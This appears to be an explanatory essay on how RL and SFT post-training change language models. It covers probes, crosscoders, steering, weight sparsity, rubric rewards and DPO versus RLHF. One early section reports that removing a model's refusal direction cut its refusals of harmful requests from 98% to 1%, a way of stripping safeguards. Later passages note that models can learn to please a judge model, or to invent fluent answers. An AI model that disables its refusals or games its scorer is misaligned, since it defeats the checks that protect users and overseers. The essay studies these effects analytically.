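Du and colleagues also compared how the models represent truth. For each model, they subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones to find a direction that separates the two. A probe built from the base model's direction classified the instruct model's hidden states about as accurately as one built from the instruct model's own direction, with differences of less than four percentage points on six test sets. Adding the base model's direction to the instruct model's hidden state flipped the model's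 judgements between true and false as effectively as adding the instruct model's own direction.

The results for refusal were different. Du and colleagues used harmful and harmless requests to compute a refusal direction in each model, then added each direction to the hidden states of Llama's instruct version or removed it from them. The table includes a third model, whose only post-training was SFT.

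| Direction used in the instruct model | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Its own | 1% | 100% |
| The SFT model's | 36% | 98% |
| The base model's | 95% | 8% |

The base model already refused 21% of the harmful requests, and adding its own refusal direction made it refuse 59% of the harmless ones. Adding the base model's direction to the SFT model still made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing that direction had no effect on its refusals of harmful ones, so the model's ordinary refusals no longer depended on it. Du and colleagues counted any answer that began with a stock phrase such as "I can't" as a refusal, so part of what changed may be the wording.

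Developers make instruct models with some mixture of SFT, preference training and RL, so these comparisons are evidence about post-training in general. The SFT model's map of facts matched the base model's about as closely as the instruct model's did, and its truth direction transferred equally well. These tests did not detect whatever makes models forget more after SFT than after RL in other experiments.

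### RL and SFT from the same base model

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, made a more direct comparison. They trained each of two models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, on 47,000 mathematics problems, once with RL (GRPO) and once with SFT on correct answers from a larger Qwen model. The two methods had very different effects outside mathematics. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before training, 76.1% after RL and 30.1% after SFT.

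A truth or refusal direction requires a researcher to choose the concept beforehand. Shi and colleagues used a crosscoder, which learns its own list of features from the hidden states of two or more models. For each token, an encoder reads the hidden states of all the models and activates a few features. A separate decoder for each model then rebuilds that model's hidden state as a sum of vectors, one for each active feature. If a feature matters to only one model, its vector is long in that model's decoder and short in the other's. For a base model and a trained one, the score is

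length in trained model / (length in base model + length in trained model)

A feature with a score of 0.5 contributes equally to both models. A feature with a score near 1 is found only in the trained model, and one with a score near 0 is found only in the base model.

Most features scored close to 0.5 after either kind of training. After SFT, many others scored above 0.8 and some scored near 0, so SFT had added specialised features and abandoned old ones. Few features scored at either extreme after RL. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and again with a crosscoder that covered the base, SFT and RL models together.

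The score compares only the lengths of the vectors, so a feature could point in different directions in the base and trained models and still score 0.5. The crosscoders also covered only the middle layer. Shi and colleagues ran SFT at fifty times the learning rate of RL and on text from another model. Either the learning rate or the text could have produced many of the specialised features, although they attribute the differences solely to the training method.

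The SFT model's specialised features appeared early and mostly stayed. In the RL model, the set of 50 most distinctive features usually changed from one checkpoint to the next. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that RL reorganises the model's features throughout training. The changes could also be noise, because few RL features stood out at all, so small differences would decide which ones made the top 50.

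They then looked for the features behind RL's gains. For five multiple-choice benchmarks, they took the questions the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and selected features that were more active in the RL model on all five. This left 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. Setting them to zero made the RL model get 14% to 46% of those questions wrong, depending on model and benchmark. Raising them to a high fixed level in the base model corrected 13% to 56% of its errors.

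The choice of questions may make both effects look stronger than they are. The RL model had answered every question correctly and the base model had answered every one wrong, so an edit could only lower the RL model's score or raise the base model's. An edit that made the base model guess at random would correct a quarter of its errors on four-option questions, and several of the gains were no larger than that. On PIQA, an additional test with two options per question, raising the features corrected 28% of errors in one model and 33% in the other, while guessing would have corrected half.

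The effects on some benchmarks were clearly larger than guessing would produce, so the features probably influence how the models answer. But all the tests were multiple choice, and a feature that helps a model choose among listed options would affect the results on all of them. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen features, and including questions that both models got right, would help show whether these features support reasoning in general.

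### Learning when to use a reasoning step

RL-trained reasoning models often check a result, go back and try another approach, or set themselves an intermediate goal. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked whether base models could already do these things and lacked only the habit of doing them at the right time. They tried to reproduce a trained model's performance by steering its base model:

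1. They grouped the sentences in the trained model's reasoning by their hidden states, which gave between 5 and 15 categories of reasoning step.
2. For each category, they found a vector that made the base model more likely to continue as the trained model would when they added it to the base model's hidden state.
3. During a test, the base model wrote the answer. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the trained model's hidden state determined the category, and the program added that category's vector to the base model's hidden state.

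On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-32B scored 61% by itself and 82% with steering, while its RL-trained version scored 96%, so steering closed 60% of the gap between the two. A version of the same base model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.5%, but steering towards it raised the base model's score only to 66%, closing 15% of the gap.

Across three mathematics benchmarks, steering closed an average of 76% of the gap for four RL-trained models. The program steered only 5% to 12% of tokens in the RL pairs. The paper reports 11% of the gap closed for four distilled models, but its results for the three benchmarks average about 8.5%. The result for QwQ-32B, which was trained with SFT and then RL, was closer to those of the distilled models.

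Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. Their controls support the claim about RL. Steering with randomly chosen categories closed less than 30% of the gap, and steering along random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

The trained model still had to run alongside the base model throughout, as it did when Zhang and colleagues replaced about 4% of a base model's tokens with the RL model's choices. But here the trained model determined only where to push, which category to push toward and, in part, how hard, so the base model had to find the words itself. This result is therefore stronger evidence than Zhang and colleagues' that the base model could already carry out the steps.

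Steering doesn't account for everything RL added. For the two largest RL models, it closed only 49% to 60% of the gap on the two harder benchmarks. The rest may be abilities the base model lacked, or abilities it had that a dozen fixed vectors cannot bring out. The same doubt applies to the distilled models, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, because a poor set of vectors would produce the same shortfall as a missing ability.

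### A feature for tool calls

In one case, a single feature had a large effect on a behaviour that RL had strengthened. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that RL had trained to call software tools in a fixed format. Their crosscoder had some features reserved for each model and others shared by both. When they strengthened one feature reserved for the RL model, the share of its answers that called a listed tool rose by 65 percentage points.

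In one of their examples, the prompt listed seven tools for handling lists and text but contained no clear request. Before the edit, the RL model replied with a question about what the user wanted. Afterwards, it produced a fictitious user request to split a list into chunks of two and called the correct tool for it. The scoring counted the first answer as a failure and the second as a success. The feature evidently makes the model more likely to call a tool, whether or not anyone has asked for something that needs one. Shportko and colleagues found that the text that activated such features was mostly formatting markers, such as the tag that opens a tool call.

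The ability to choose a tool seems less specific to the RL model than the ability to use the required format. When Shportko and colleagues passed the base model's hidden states through the crosscoder and back, the base model named a suitable tool in 6.8% of its answers, up from zero, but never in the required format. They suggest that the two models partly share the features for selecting a tool, while the features for the format are specific to the RL model.

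They do not claim that RL gave the model an ability it had lacked, because they never searched for a prompt that would bring out the base model's best performance. The 65-point gain came from the best of many combinations of features and strengths, measured on 40 prompts and not repeated on new ones. The crosscoder's design also reserves features for the RL model in advance, so the existence of such features is weak evidence by itself. An ordinary crosscoder without reserved features reached a similar gain of 70 points, but only by changing 33 features at once.

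### Does RL change only a few weights?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after RL or preference training. This training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The paper suggests that this may be why RL preserves a model's abilities better than SFT does.

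However, they counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001, and the models stored their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding cancels any change smaller than about 0.00006. At a typical RL learning rate of 0.000001, one update moves a weight by roughly 0.000001, far too little to survive rounding. SFT at fifty times that rate moves it by about 0.00005 per update, close to the rounding threshold. Some training programs keep a more precise copy of the weights while they run, but rounding the finished model to bfloat16 would still hide small changes.

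Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by repeating their training in float32, a format with about seven significant digits. The resulting models performed identically, but their weight updates were no longer sparse. RL had been changing weights throughout the network, mostly by amounts too small for bfloat16 to record.

Rounding may explain other patterns that Mukherjee and colleagues found. The unchanged weights were spread evenly across the network, except in layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden state between other operations and whose weights hardly changed. These weights are typically much larger than the rest, and the gap between bfloat16 numbers just above 1 is almost 0.008, so small updates can be rounded away. Two runs with different random seeds also changed many of the same weights. The overlap was about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance. The gaps between bfloat16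 numbers are smaller for small weights, so those weights would tend to change in both runs.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that sparsity did not depend on RL. SFT on correct answers sampled from the model left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. They concluded that the main cause was training on text to which the model already assigned high probability. Rounding is compatible with this conclusion, because such text requires smaller changes. The learning rate, which strongly affected forgetting in Piskorz and colleagues' distillation experiments, also affects how many changes are large enough to survive rounding.

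In another experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models did as well as the originals or better. The tiny changes that rounding removes are thus unnecessary for the new behaviour, and skipping them could save computation. But the weights that stay the same are not a separate store of old knowledge. RL's changes to each weight matrix were also nearly full-rank, so they could not be reduced to movement along a few directions. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same for every method they tested, including SFT.

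A small change to the weights can produce a large change in what the model can do. In GPT-2, shifts too small to notice in any one weight added up to a large drop in toxicity. Shenfeld and colleagues found that some training runs changed the weights a lot without causing forgetting, while others caused forgetting after changing them only a little.

### What it means to keep a representation

A model can keep its representation of truth and still lose facts. Suppose training makes a model forget which country each of ten small towns is in but leaves its knowledge of several hundred cities intact. A probe trained on the base model would still separate true from false statements along the same direction. It would misclassify some statements about the ten towns, but this would barely affect its average accuracy. A preserved truth direction is therefore evidence that the model still distinguishes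 statements it represents as true from those it represents as false, but finding out whether it has kept a particular fact requires testing that fact.

Hidden states can also change without changing the answers, as when one layer starts to encode a fact differently and the next layer adjusts to the new form. This may partly explain why the size of the change in internal activity predicted forgetting so poorly in Shenfeld and colleagues' toy task. The amount of internal change that accompanied a given amount of forgetting also differed between training methods in that task.

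Copying hidden states between models comes closest to testing whether a single fact survives training, but the choice of layer matters. For example, a researcher could prompt the model that answers every question with "no comment" for the capital of France, prompt the base model for the capital of Italy, and copy a hidden state from the first into the second. If the copy comes from an early layer, the base model might output "Paris" only because the copied state identifies France and the base model's own weights supply the capital. The copy has to come from a layer after the trained model would have retrieved the answer but before the refusal replaces it. If the base model then outputs "Paris", the trained model must have retrieved it. If it outputs something else, the fact may be gone, or the trained model may now encode it in a form that the base model cannot use, as often seems to have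 happened in Du and colleagues' tests.

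## Objectives that people can judge but cannot demonstrate

Most direct comparisons of RL with SFT use problems that suit both methods, because a person or a stronger model can write out the correct answer. For many other goals, nobody can write such an answer, or the answers people write teach the model the wrong thing.

SFT needs a target answer for every prompt, while RL needs only a score for the answers the model produces. The person or program giving the score doesn't have to be able to write a good answer, but the model's attempts must differ enough for the score to separate better ones from worse ones. Developers also rely on a score when they pick the best of a model's own samples and run SFT on them. For this reason, Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, counts any method with an external scoring function as RL.

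### Recognising a backflip

People can sometimes recognize success at a task they could not perform themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips. A person can easily judge a video of the attempt, but to demonstrate a backflip they would have had to specify the forces at the robot's joints from moment to moment, and nobody has practice moving a body like that.

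A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A network learned from these choices to predict a reward for every moment. It learned in the same way as a reward model for language, except that the rewards were added up over each clip. Meanwhile, an RL algorithm trained Hopper to maximise the predicted reward, and Hopper's new attempts supplied clips for further comparisons. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

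Hopper had no pretraining, and random movements almost never produce a backflip. A pass/fail reward would have given it almost nothing to learn from, just as it would for an untrained language model that had to produce a correct sentence. Comparisons avoid this problem because one failed attempt can be closer to a backflip than another. Christiano and colleagues saw the same benefit in Enduro, a racing game in which an agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car. People preferred clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their judgements outperformed one trained on the game's own score.

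A backflip can be rewarded with a hand-coded formula, although Christiano and colleagues thought it unclear how anyone could write one. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) describes training an agent on such a formula, taken from their work, as a comparison for a method that scored the agent using one example video and human ratings. A video can show a backflip, but it doesn't record the joint forces that produce the motion, so it can be used to score an agent but not as a target for SFT.

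### The quality of a whole summary

People can write summaries, so SFT has targets to imitate. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) argues that imitation is still the wrong objective, because the loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms. Suppose the human summary reads "The meeting is on Tuesday". A model that gives "Tuesday" and "Thursday" a probability of 0.5 each has a loss of 0.69 at the day token. A model that is certain of the day but divides its probability equally between "meeting" and "gathering" has the same loss at the "meeting" token. Someone reading the finished summaries would mark down only the first model, because it gets the day wrong half the time.

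SFT also trains the model to imitate the weaker summaries in its data. At the optimum, the model would produce good and bad summaries in the same proportions as the human writers, so it would win only half of its comparisons with theirs.

Stiennon and colleagues used about 123,000 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by the person who wrote the post. They first trained models on these summaries with SFT. Then they collected about 65,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries, fitted a reward model, and ran PPO with one reward for each complete summary and a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RL model's summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. When people rated overall quality on a seven-point scale, 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter RL model's summaries got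 the top mark, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the human summaries.

The RL models wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between RL and SFT at 6.7 billion parameters. With length held equal, people still preferred the larger RL model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. But the human summaries were written by Reddit users, not professional editors. The RL models also benefited from 65,000 extra judgements, and Stiennon and colleagues did not test how well SFT would have done if the same labour had gone into writing better summaries.

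PPO uses an extra network to estimate the baseline, and this network can share weights with the policy. Stiennon and colleagues kept the two separate because updates meant for the baseline could otherwise partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training.

### Goals of avoiding something

A goal can also be to leave something out, such as insults or dangerous instructions. Good example answers convey this only by omission. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a dangerous instruction and the SFT data contain none. Eliminating these answers lowers the average loss per answer by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. Harmless uncertainty over an even choice between "meeting" and "gathering" adds about seventy times as much to the loss. A reward lets developers set the weight of an error directly. If an ordinary answer gets a reward of 1 and a dangerous one −100, eliminating the dangerous 1% raises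 the average reward from −0.01 to 1.

Goldberg makes a more general argument from learning theory. A teacher who only gives examples can mislead a learner by withholding some, whereas a learner who can test guesses on a truthful teacher will find its own mistakes. If the examples of a rule are 4, 8 and 12, the rule might be "even numbers" or "any whole number", and no further correct example will rule out the broader one, but being told that 7 doesn't fit will. Language models get some of this information from SFT, since raising the probability of the examples lowers that of everything else, but the effect is weak for rare errors.

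Rare errors are hard to correct with RL, because an ordinary training run may never sample a dangerous answer that the model gives once in a million attempts. Developers can deliberately prompt the model for such answers or supply them in advance, as Lee and colleagues did when they trained GPT-2 on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations.

### Answers that depend on what the model knows

The right answer to a factual question is usually easy to write down. It is harder to know whether the model should give that answer, because if it doesn't have the fact, the honest reply is "I don't know". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a lecture at UC Berkeley in April 2023 that this is a reason to use RL. The lecture is available as Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*, and Goldberg's essay gives the argument in more detail.

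The Decoder's report of the lecture gives two of Schulman's examples. In the first, the SFT data contain a question about the genre of Star Wars, with the label "Sci-Fi". A model that learned this in pretraining learns to state what it knows. In the second, the question is what the Han Solo spin-off film is called, and the label is "Solo". A model whose pretraining data never mentioned the film learns to give a title even when it doesn't know one. Both labels are correct, but what a model learns from them depends on what it already knew.

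| Label | The model has the fact | The model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | It learns to state what it knows | It learns to invent an answer |
| "I don't know" | It learns to withhold what it knows | It learns to admit ignorance |

The labeller chooses the row without knowing which column applies. Always giving the correct answer avoids the lower left cell but allows the upper right one. When a model lacks a fact, the best it can do on such data is to spread its probability over plausible answers. It never learns to say "I don't know", because that is never the label. Labellers could write "I don't know" for questions that seem obscure, but the model would then learn which questions sound obscure to people. Goldberg compares this to a rule such as never answering questions about people, which is a weak proxy for knowing when one is ignorant.

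Readers of the essay objected that fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights, so it may store the title of the film. That is consistent with Goldberg's argument. Memorising one more fact does no harm, but developers train on a few thousand questions hoping that the behaviour will carry over to millions of others, and the model learns to answer those whether or not it knows the answer.

Copying another model's answers has the same flaw, because the two models have different knowledge. A small model trained on ChatGPT's answers learns to assert facts that only ChatGPT has. It also learns to decline questions that ChatGPT declined, even if it could answer them.

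### A reward for admitting ignorance

Goldberg suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining, and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. Let these be 1, 0 and −c. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for giving it is

p − c(1 − p) = (1 + c)p − c

Abstaining scores 0, so answering has a higher expected score only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). That threshold is 0.75 at c = 3, 0.5 at c = 1 and 0 at c = 0, where a guess with any chance of success has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The table applies the rule to 300 questions, 100 each at confidence levels of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2.

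| Penalty c | Threshold | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 170 | 130 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 90 | 10 | 200 |

Raising c from 1 to 3 prevents 40 errors but also removes 60 correct answers. As c grows without limit, the threshold approaches 1, and the model ends up much like the one that answers everything with "no comment" even though it still has the facts.

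The scorer needs to know the right answers but nothing about the model. The model's knowledge affects the reward through its own answers, because those it gives on weak internal evidence are wrong more often and lose reward. For this to work, the model's internal activity must differ between what it knows and what it is guessing. Schulman thought that language models could make this distinction, at least for simple questions. Gekhman and colleagues later trained probes on models' hidden states and found a good deal of information about correctness there.

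The threshold applies to questions whose answers the model cannot learn during the run. If a training question repeats and the model sometimes gets it right, always giving the right answer earns the highest reward, so RL will tend to make the fact easier to recall. A pretrained model may also never say "I don't know", which would leave RL nothing to reinforce, so Goldberg recommends starting with some SFT examples of abstaining. Under this plan, which is also Schulman's, the model learns the phrase from SFT and then learns when to use it through RL.

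Choosing c in advance builds one level of caution into the model. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, describe an alternative from earlier work, in which the model gives an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. When the chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². With a 60% chance of being right, for example, a model that reports 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, and one that claims certainty earns 0.2. The model therefore does best to give its most probable answer and report its confidence accurately, and users can apply whatever threshold they like.

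Puri and colleagues extend this to questions with several acceptable answers, such as the possible diagnoses for a list of symptoms. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to name three diagnoses in one response, with a reward for each correct one. The response contained about 27% more correct diagnoses and used 43% fewer tokens than three separate attempts by a model trained to give a single diagnosis. However, its first diagnosis was right in 42% of cases, compared with 50% for the single-diagnosis model.

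### Labels made by sampling the model

Developers could also use SFT to get truthful answers to such questions, although Goldberg concludes that they must use RL. Before writing the labels, they would test which questions the model can answer by sampling 20 answers to each and checking them against the correct one. If at least half were right, they would use the correct answer as the SFT label, and otherwise "I don't know". These labels would match the decisions that the reward would favour at c = 1.

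But such a dataset fits only the model that developers sampled, and only for a time. A different model needs new labels, and if later training makes a fact easier to recall, an old "I don't know" label teaches the model to withhold it. The labels are also noisy near the threshold. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, there is a 13% chance that it gets fewer than ten of 20 samples right, and the question then gets the wrong label. Developers can fix these problems by sampling and relabelling throughout training, which comes close to RL with a pass/fail filter. These problems show that the training signal has to depend on what this particular model currently knows, though not that RL is indispensable. RL meets that condition automatically because it scores the model's current answers.

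RL with a different reward may not help. A commenter on Goldberg's essay pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the SFT models made things up less often than the RL models. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model. The measurements came from tasks such as summarisation, in which the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, so they do not directly test what a model does when it lacks a fact. But InstructGPT's reward came from people choosing between two answers, with no fixed penalty for error. Schulman acknowledged that a reward model trained this way reflects what people find convincing and gives no useful measure of how much better one answer is than another. If labellers can't check a claim, they may well prefer a fluent invention to "I don't know". As Puri and colleagues note, the usual pass/fail reward in RLVR also encourages guessing,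 since it corresponds to c = 0.

### Rubrics and model judges

Having people judge every answer is slow and expensive, and by 2023 Goldberg expected language models to take over much of this work. He proposed that the model write its own answer and a second model check whether it means the same as a reference answer written by a person. The model's answer is then scored against the reference but can be worded differently.

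A rubric, a written list of criteria for one particular prompt, gives the judge more to go on. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is that criterion's weight. With a single criterion that a program can check, this is RLVR. They gave weights of 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to avoiding a named pitfall.

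One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 to avoid overcorrection. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the formula and recommending the safe dose), three important ones (explaining the partial correction, showing the arithmetic and using the patient's data), one optional one and one pitfall, weighing 5.3 in total. An answer that works through the formula correctly and then recommends all 780 units meets criteria worth 2.4 of the 5.3 and scores 0.45. An answer that just says "about 150 units" meets the safe-dose criterion and avoids the pitfall but scores 0.36, so a sum of individually sensible criteria can rank a risky answer above a safe one.

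Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This did better overall than the weighted sum, which they describe as potentially brittle. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt and using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the judge. One experiment used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They trained on about 3,500 of the prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

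| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| RL, judge sees only the prompt and the answer | 23.9 |
| RL, judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| RL, model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| RL, rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |
| RL, model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

Experts could demonstrate good answers here, but SFT on their answers did worst. Compared with an unaided judge, giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric added about eight points, and giving it a rubric based on a reference added twelve. Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference did about as well as the physicians' own, so experts may be needed more for the answers than for the criteria. A generic list applied to every prompt did worse than rubrics written for each one because it missed what mattered in each case.

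These scores probably overstate the benefit of training on rubrics. HealthBench also grades answers by rubric, and in the main results GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and the final test, so a model could gain by learning what that judge scores highly. The effect was smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test that depends less on the judge. Compared with training on scores the judge gave without a rubric, training on rubrics produced a relative improvement of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond and up to 31% on HealthBench.

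The experiment also gives little support to the idea that explicit warnings are especially valuable. The score was 37.2% with or without the pitfall criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the model writing the rubrics was poor at predicting which mistakes the trained model would make. Writing a rubric beforehand requires anticipating mistakes that someone reading the trained model's answers can see.

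By 2026 researchers were using rubrics well beyond medicine and science questions. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes their spread to models that take images as well as text. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes QuRL, a system for open-ended question answering that builds a rubric for each question from material on the web and uses it as the reward in GRPO. The survey also covers mathematics, where an automatic check accepts any solution that ends in the right number, but a rubric can deduct marks for spurious steps.

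## Why not train directly on the preference data?

Developers can train a policy directly on human comparisons, but fitting a reward model to them first often works better. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports that methods that sample during training generally reached much higher peak performance than methods that use a fixed dataset, at many different KL divergences from the starting model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains why the extra step shouldn't help. The reward model is fitted only to the comparisons, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than they do. Sampling from the policy adds no information either, because the reward model scores the new samples without human input.

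### DPO from the tilted distribution

DPO, the best-known direct method, starts from the formula for the tilted distribution and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

Every policy therefore implies a reward. When two answers to the same prompt are compared, log Z cancels, and the predicted probability that people prefer a to b is

σ(β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β log(π(b)/π₀(b)))

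DPO adjusts π to maximize the probability that this formula gives to the choices people made. In the example about the sky, the tilt at β = 1 multiplied the probability of B, the short answer, by 1.43 and that of A, another question, by 0.52. The logarithms of these factors are 0.35 and −0.65. They differ by 1, which is the difference in reward, so the formula gives a probability of about 73% that people prefer B to A.

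The formula depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If training halved both, the prediction would stay the same, and the freed probability could go to answers that nobody had compared.

### When the two routes must agree

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning produces the same policy as training directly on the preference data. In the simplest version, the training objective has an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. The proof uses the fact that any policy can act as a reward model by scoring each answer with its log-probability.

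1. Suppose the available reward models are exactly the scoring functions that the available policies define in this way.
2. Direct training picks the policy π̂ whose scores best predict the human choices. Fitting a reward model searches the same functions by the same criterion, so it finds the same scores, log π̂(y).
3. The best policy for a reward r, with the entropy bonus, gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)).
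4. Here exp(r(y)) is π̂(y), so RL returns π̂, the policy that direct training had already found.

By the same reasoning, RLHF and DPO agree when there is a KL penalty, provided the network can also represent the best of all possible policies for each of two losses, one with the reference model and one without it. The result holds for any set of comparisons, however small, but assumes that every stage of training reaches its exact optimum.

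Requiring the reward model and the policy to use the same functions is fairly realistic, since developers usually build both from the same network. Swamy and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of open models, using Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries. Their reward model and policy started from the same SFT model and learned from the same comparisons, and the reward model had only one extra linear layer.

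For the RL stage they used online DPO. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy then trained with the DPO loss on the best and the worst. Only the training pairs therefore differed from ordinary DPO. GPT-4o compared the results with human summaries, and the conference version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters (%) | 2.8 billion parameters (%) |
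|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Longer training doesn't explain the difference. Starting from the SFT model, DPO and online DPO took the same number of steps. Online DPO from the DPO model took the same number of steps as two passes of DPO.

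### Explanations that fall short

Samples from the current policy might be valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that the samples' labels come from a reward model fitted to the old comparisons, and that in theory one could compute the best policy for that reward model without sampling at all. The samples therefore carry no new information about preferences, but they could still be useful in practice because nobody can carry out that computation over all possible texts.

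DPO may also be poor at keeping the policy close to the base model. Reverse KL is an average over the policy's own outputs, and a fixed dataset can substitute for those outputs only if it covers whatever the policy might write. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap, but they cite earlier work in which adding an explicit reverse KL penalty to DPO did not fully close it. They also point out that their online and offline runs used the same regulariser. This is weaker evidence, because the concern is that the same regulariser works less well on a fixed dataset.

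Redundant samples could still make the search easier, just as extra filled cells make a Sudoku easier even when its solution is unique without them. To test this, the team nearly tripled the data for online DPO by adding more prompts, but the win rates rose by only 0.5 and 0.4 points.

Swamy and colleagues also tested whether reward models make better use of varied data. They built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. DPO then won 56.8% of comparisons, and adding a round of online DPO raised this to 65.2%, so online DPO's advantage does not require varied data. But online DPO starting from the SFT model won only 58.8%. Its lead over DPO shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0 once DPO was also training on the model's own samples. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the reward model was only relabelling summaries from the same source.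 The smaller lead suggests that the source of the samples explained part of the original gap, although the labeller had also changed.

Reward models might also generalise better to unfamiliar text. They ranked new summaries better than DPO's implied reward did, but they were already better on familiar ones. The average likelihood of held-out human choices was 0.593 under the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model and 0.526 under the DPO model. Better generalisation therefore still has to be explained.

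### A simple judge narrows the search

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the generation-verification gap, in which judging an output is easier to learn than producing a good one. One of their examples is a maze. Learning a reward only requires data showing that people prefer paths that reach the goal without crossing a wall, while learning a policy directly requires data about the best direction in every cell.

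Suppose the maze has 100 cells and we know its walls but not which cell is the exit. A policy picks one of four directions in each cell, so there are 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁶⁰. But there are only 100 possible exits, and a program can work out the best directions for each, so learning the exit first narrows the choice to 100 policies. Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so seven well-chosen comparisons could identify the exit, while identifying an arbitrary policy would take at least 200.

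Two-stage training can help even though it adds no information to the preference data. It fits a simple reward model to the preferences, on the assumption that such a model can explain them, and then uses computation to find a policy that the reward model scores highly.

A neural reward model could represent functions as complicated as any policy, but large networks often learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. If the true reward is simple, the fitted reward will tend to be simple too, and RL then returns only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that training directly on the preference data, but only over those policies, would give the same result as RLHF. They know of no practical way to impose this restriction other than fitting a reward model and running RL.

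DPO also implies a reward, but the network has to express it one token at a time. A reward model scores a finished summary, whereas a policy must give the next token a probability that reflects every summary that could follow. In the version with the entropy bonus, that probability is proportional to the sum of exp(r(y)) over all completions y that start with the token.

The team also tested whether judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A 6.9-billion-parameter policy generated up to 25 summaries, and a reward model selected the best one. A much smaller reward model selected about as well as one the same size as the policy. Using a larger reward model did not help a 1.4-billion-parameter policy either.

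### What happens when the gap shrinks

If this explanation is right, RL should lose its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks with the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The first limited summaries to two words, which left little to plan. The second used ROUGE-L as the reward, which roughly counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a hidden human summary. A perfect judge would need to know the hidden summary, and anyone who knew it could write it out.

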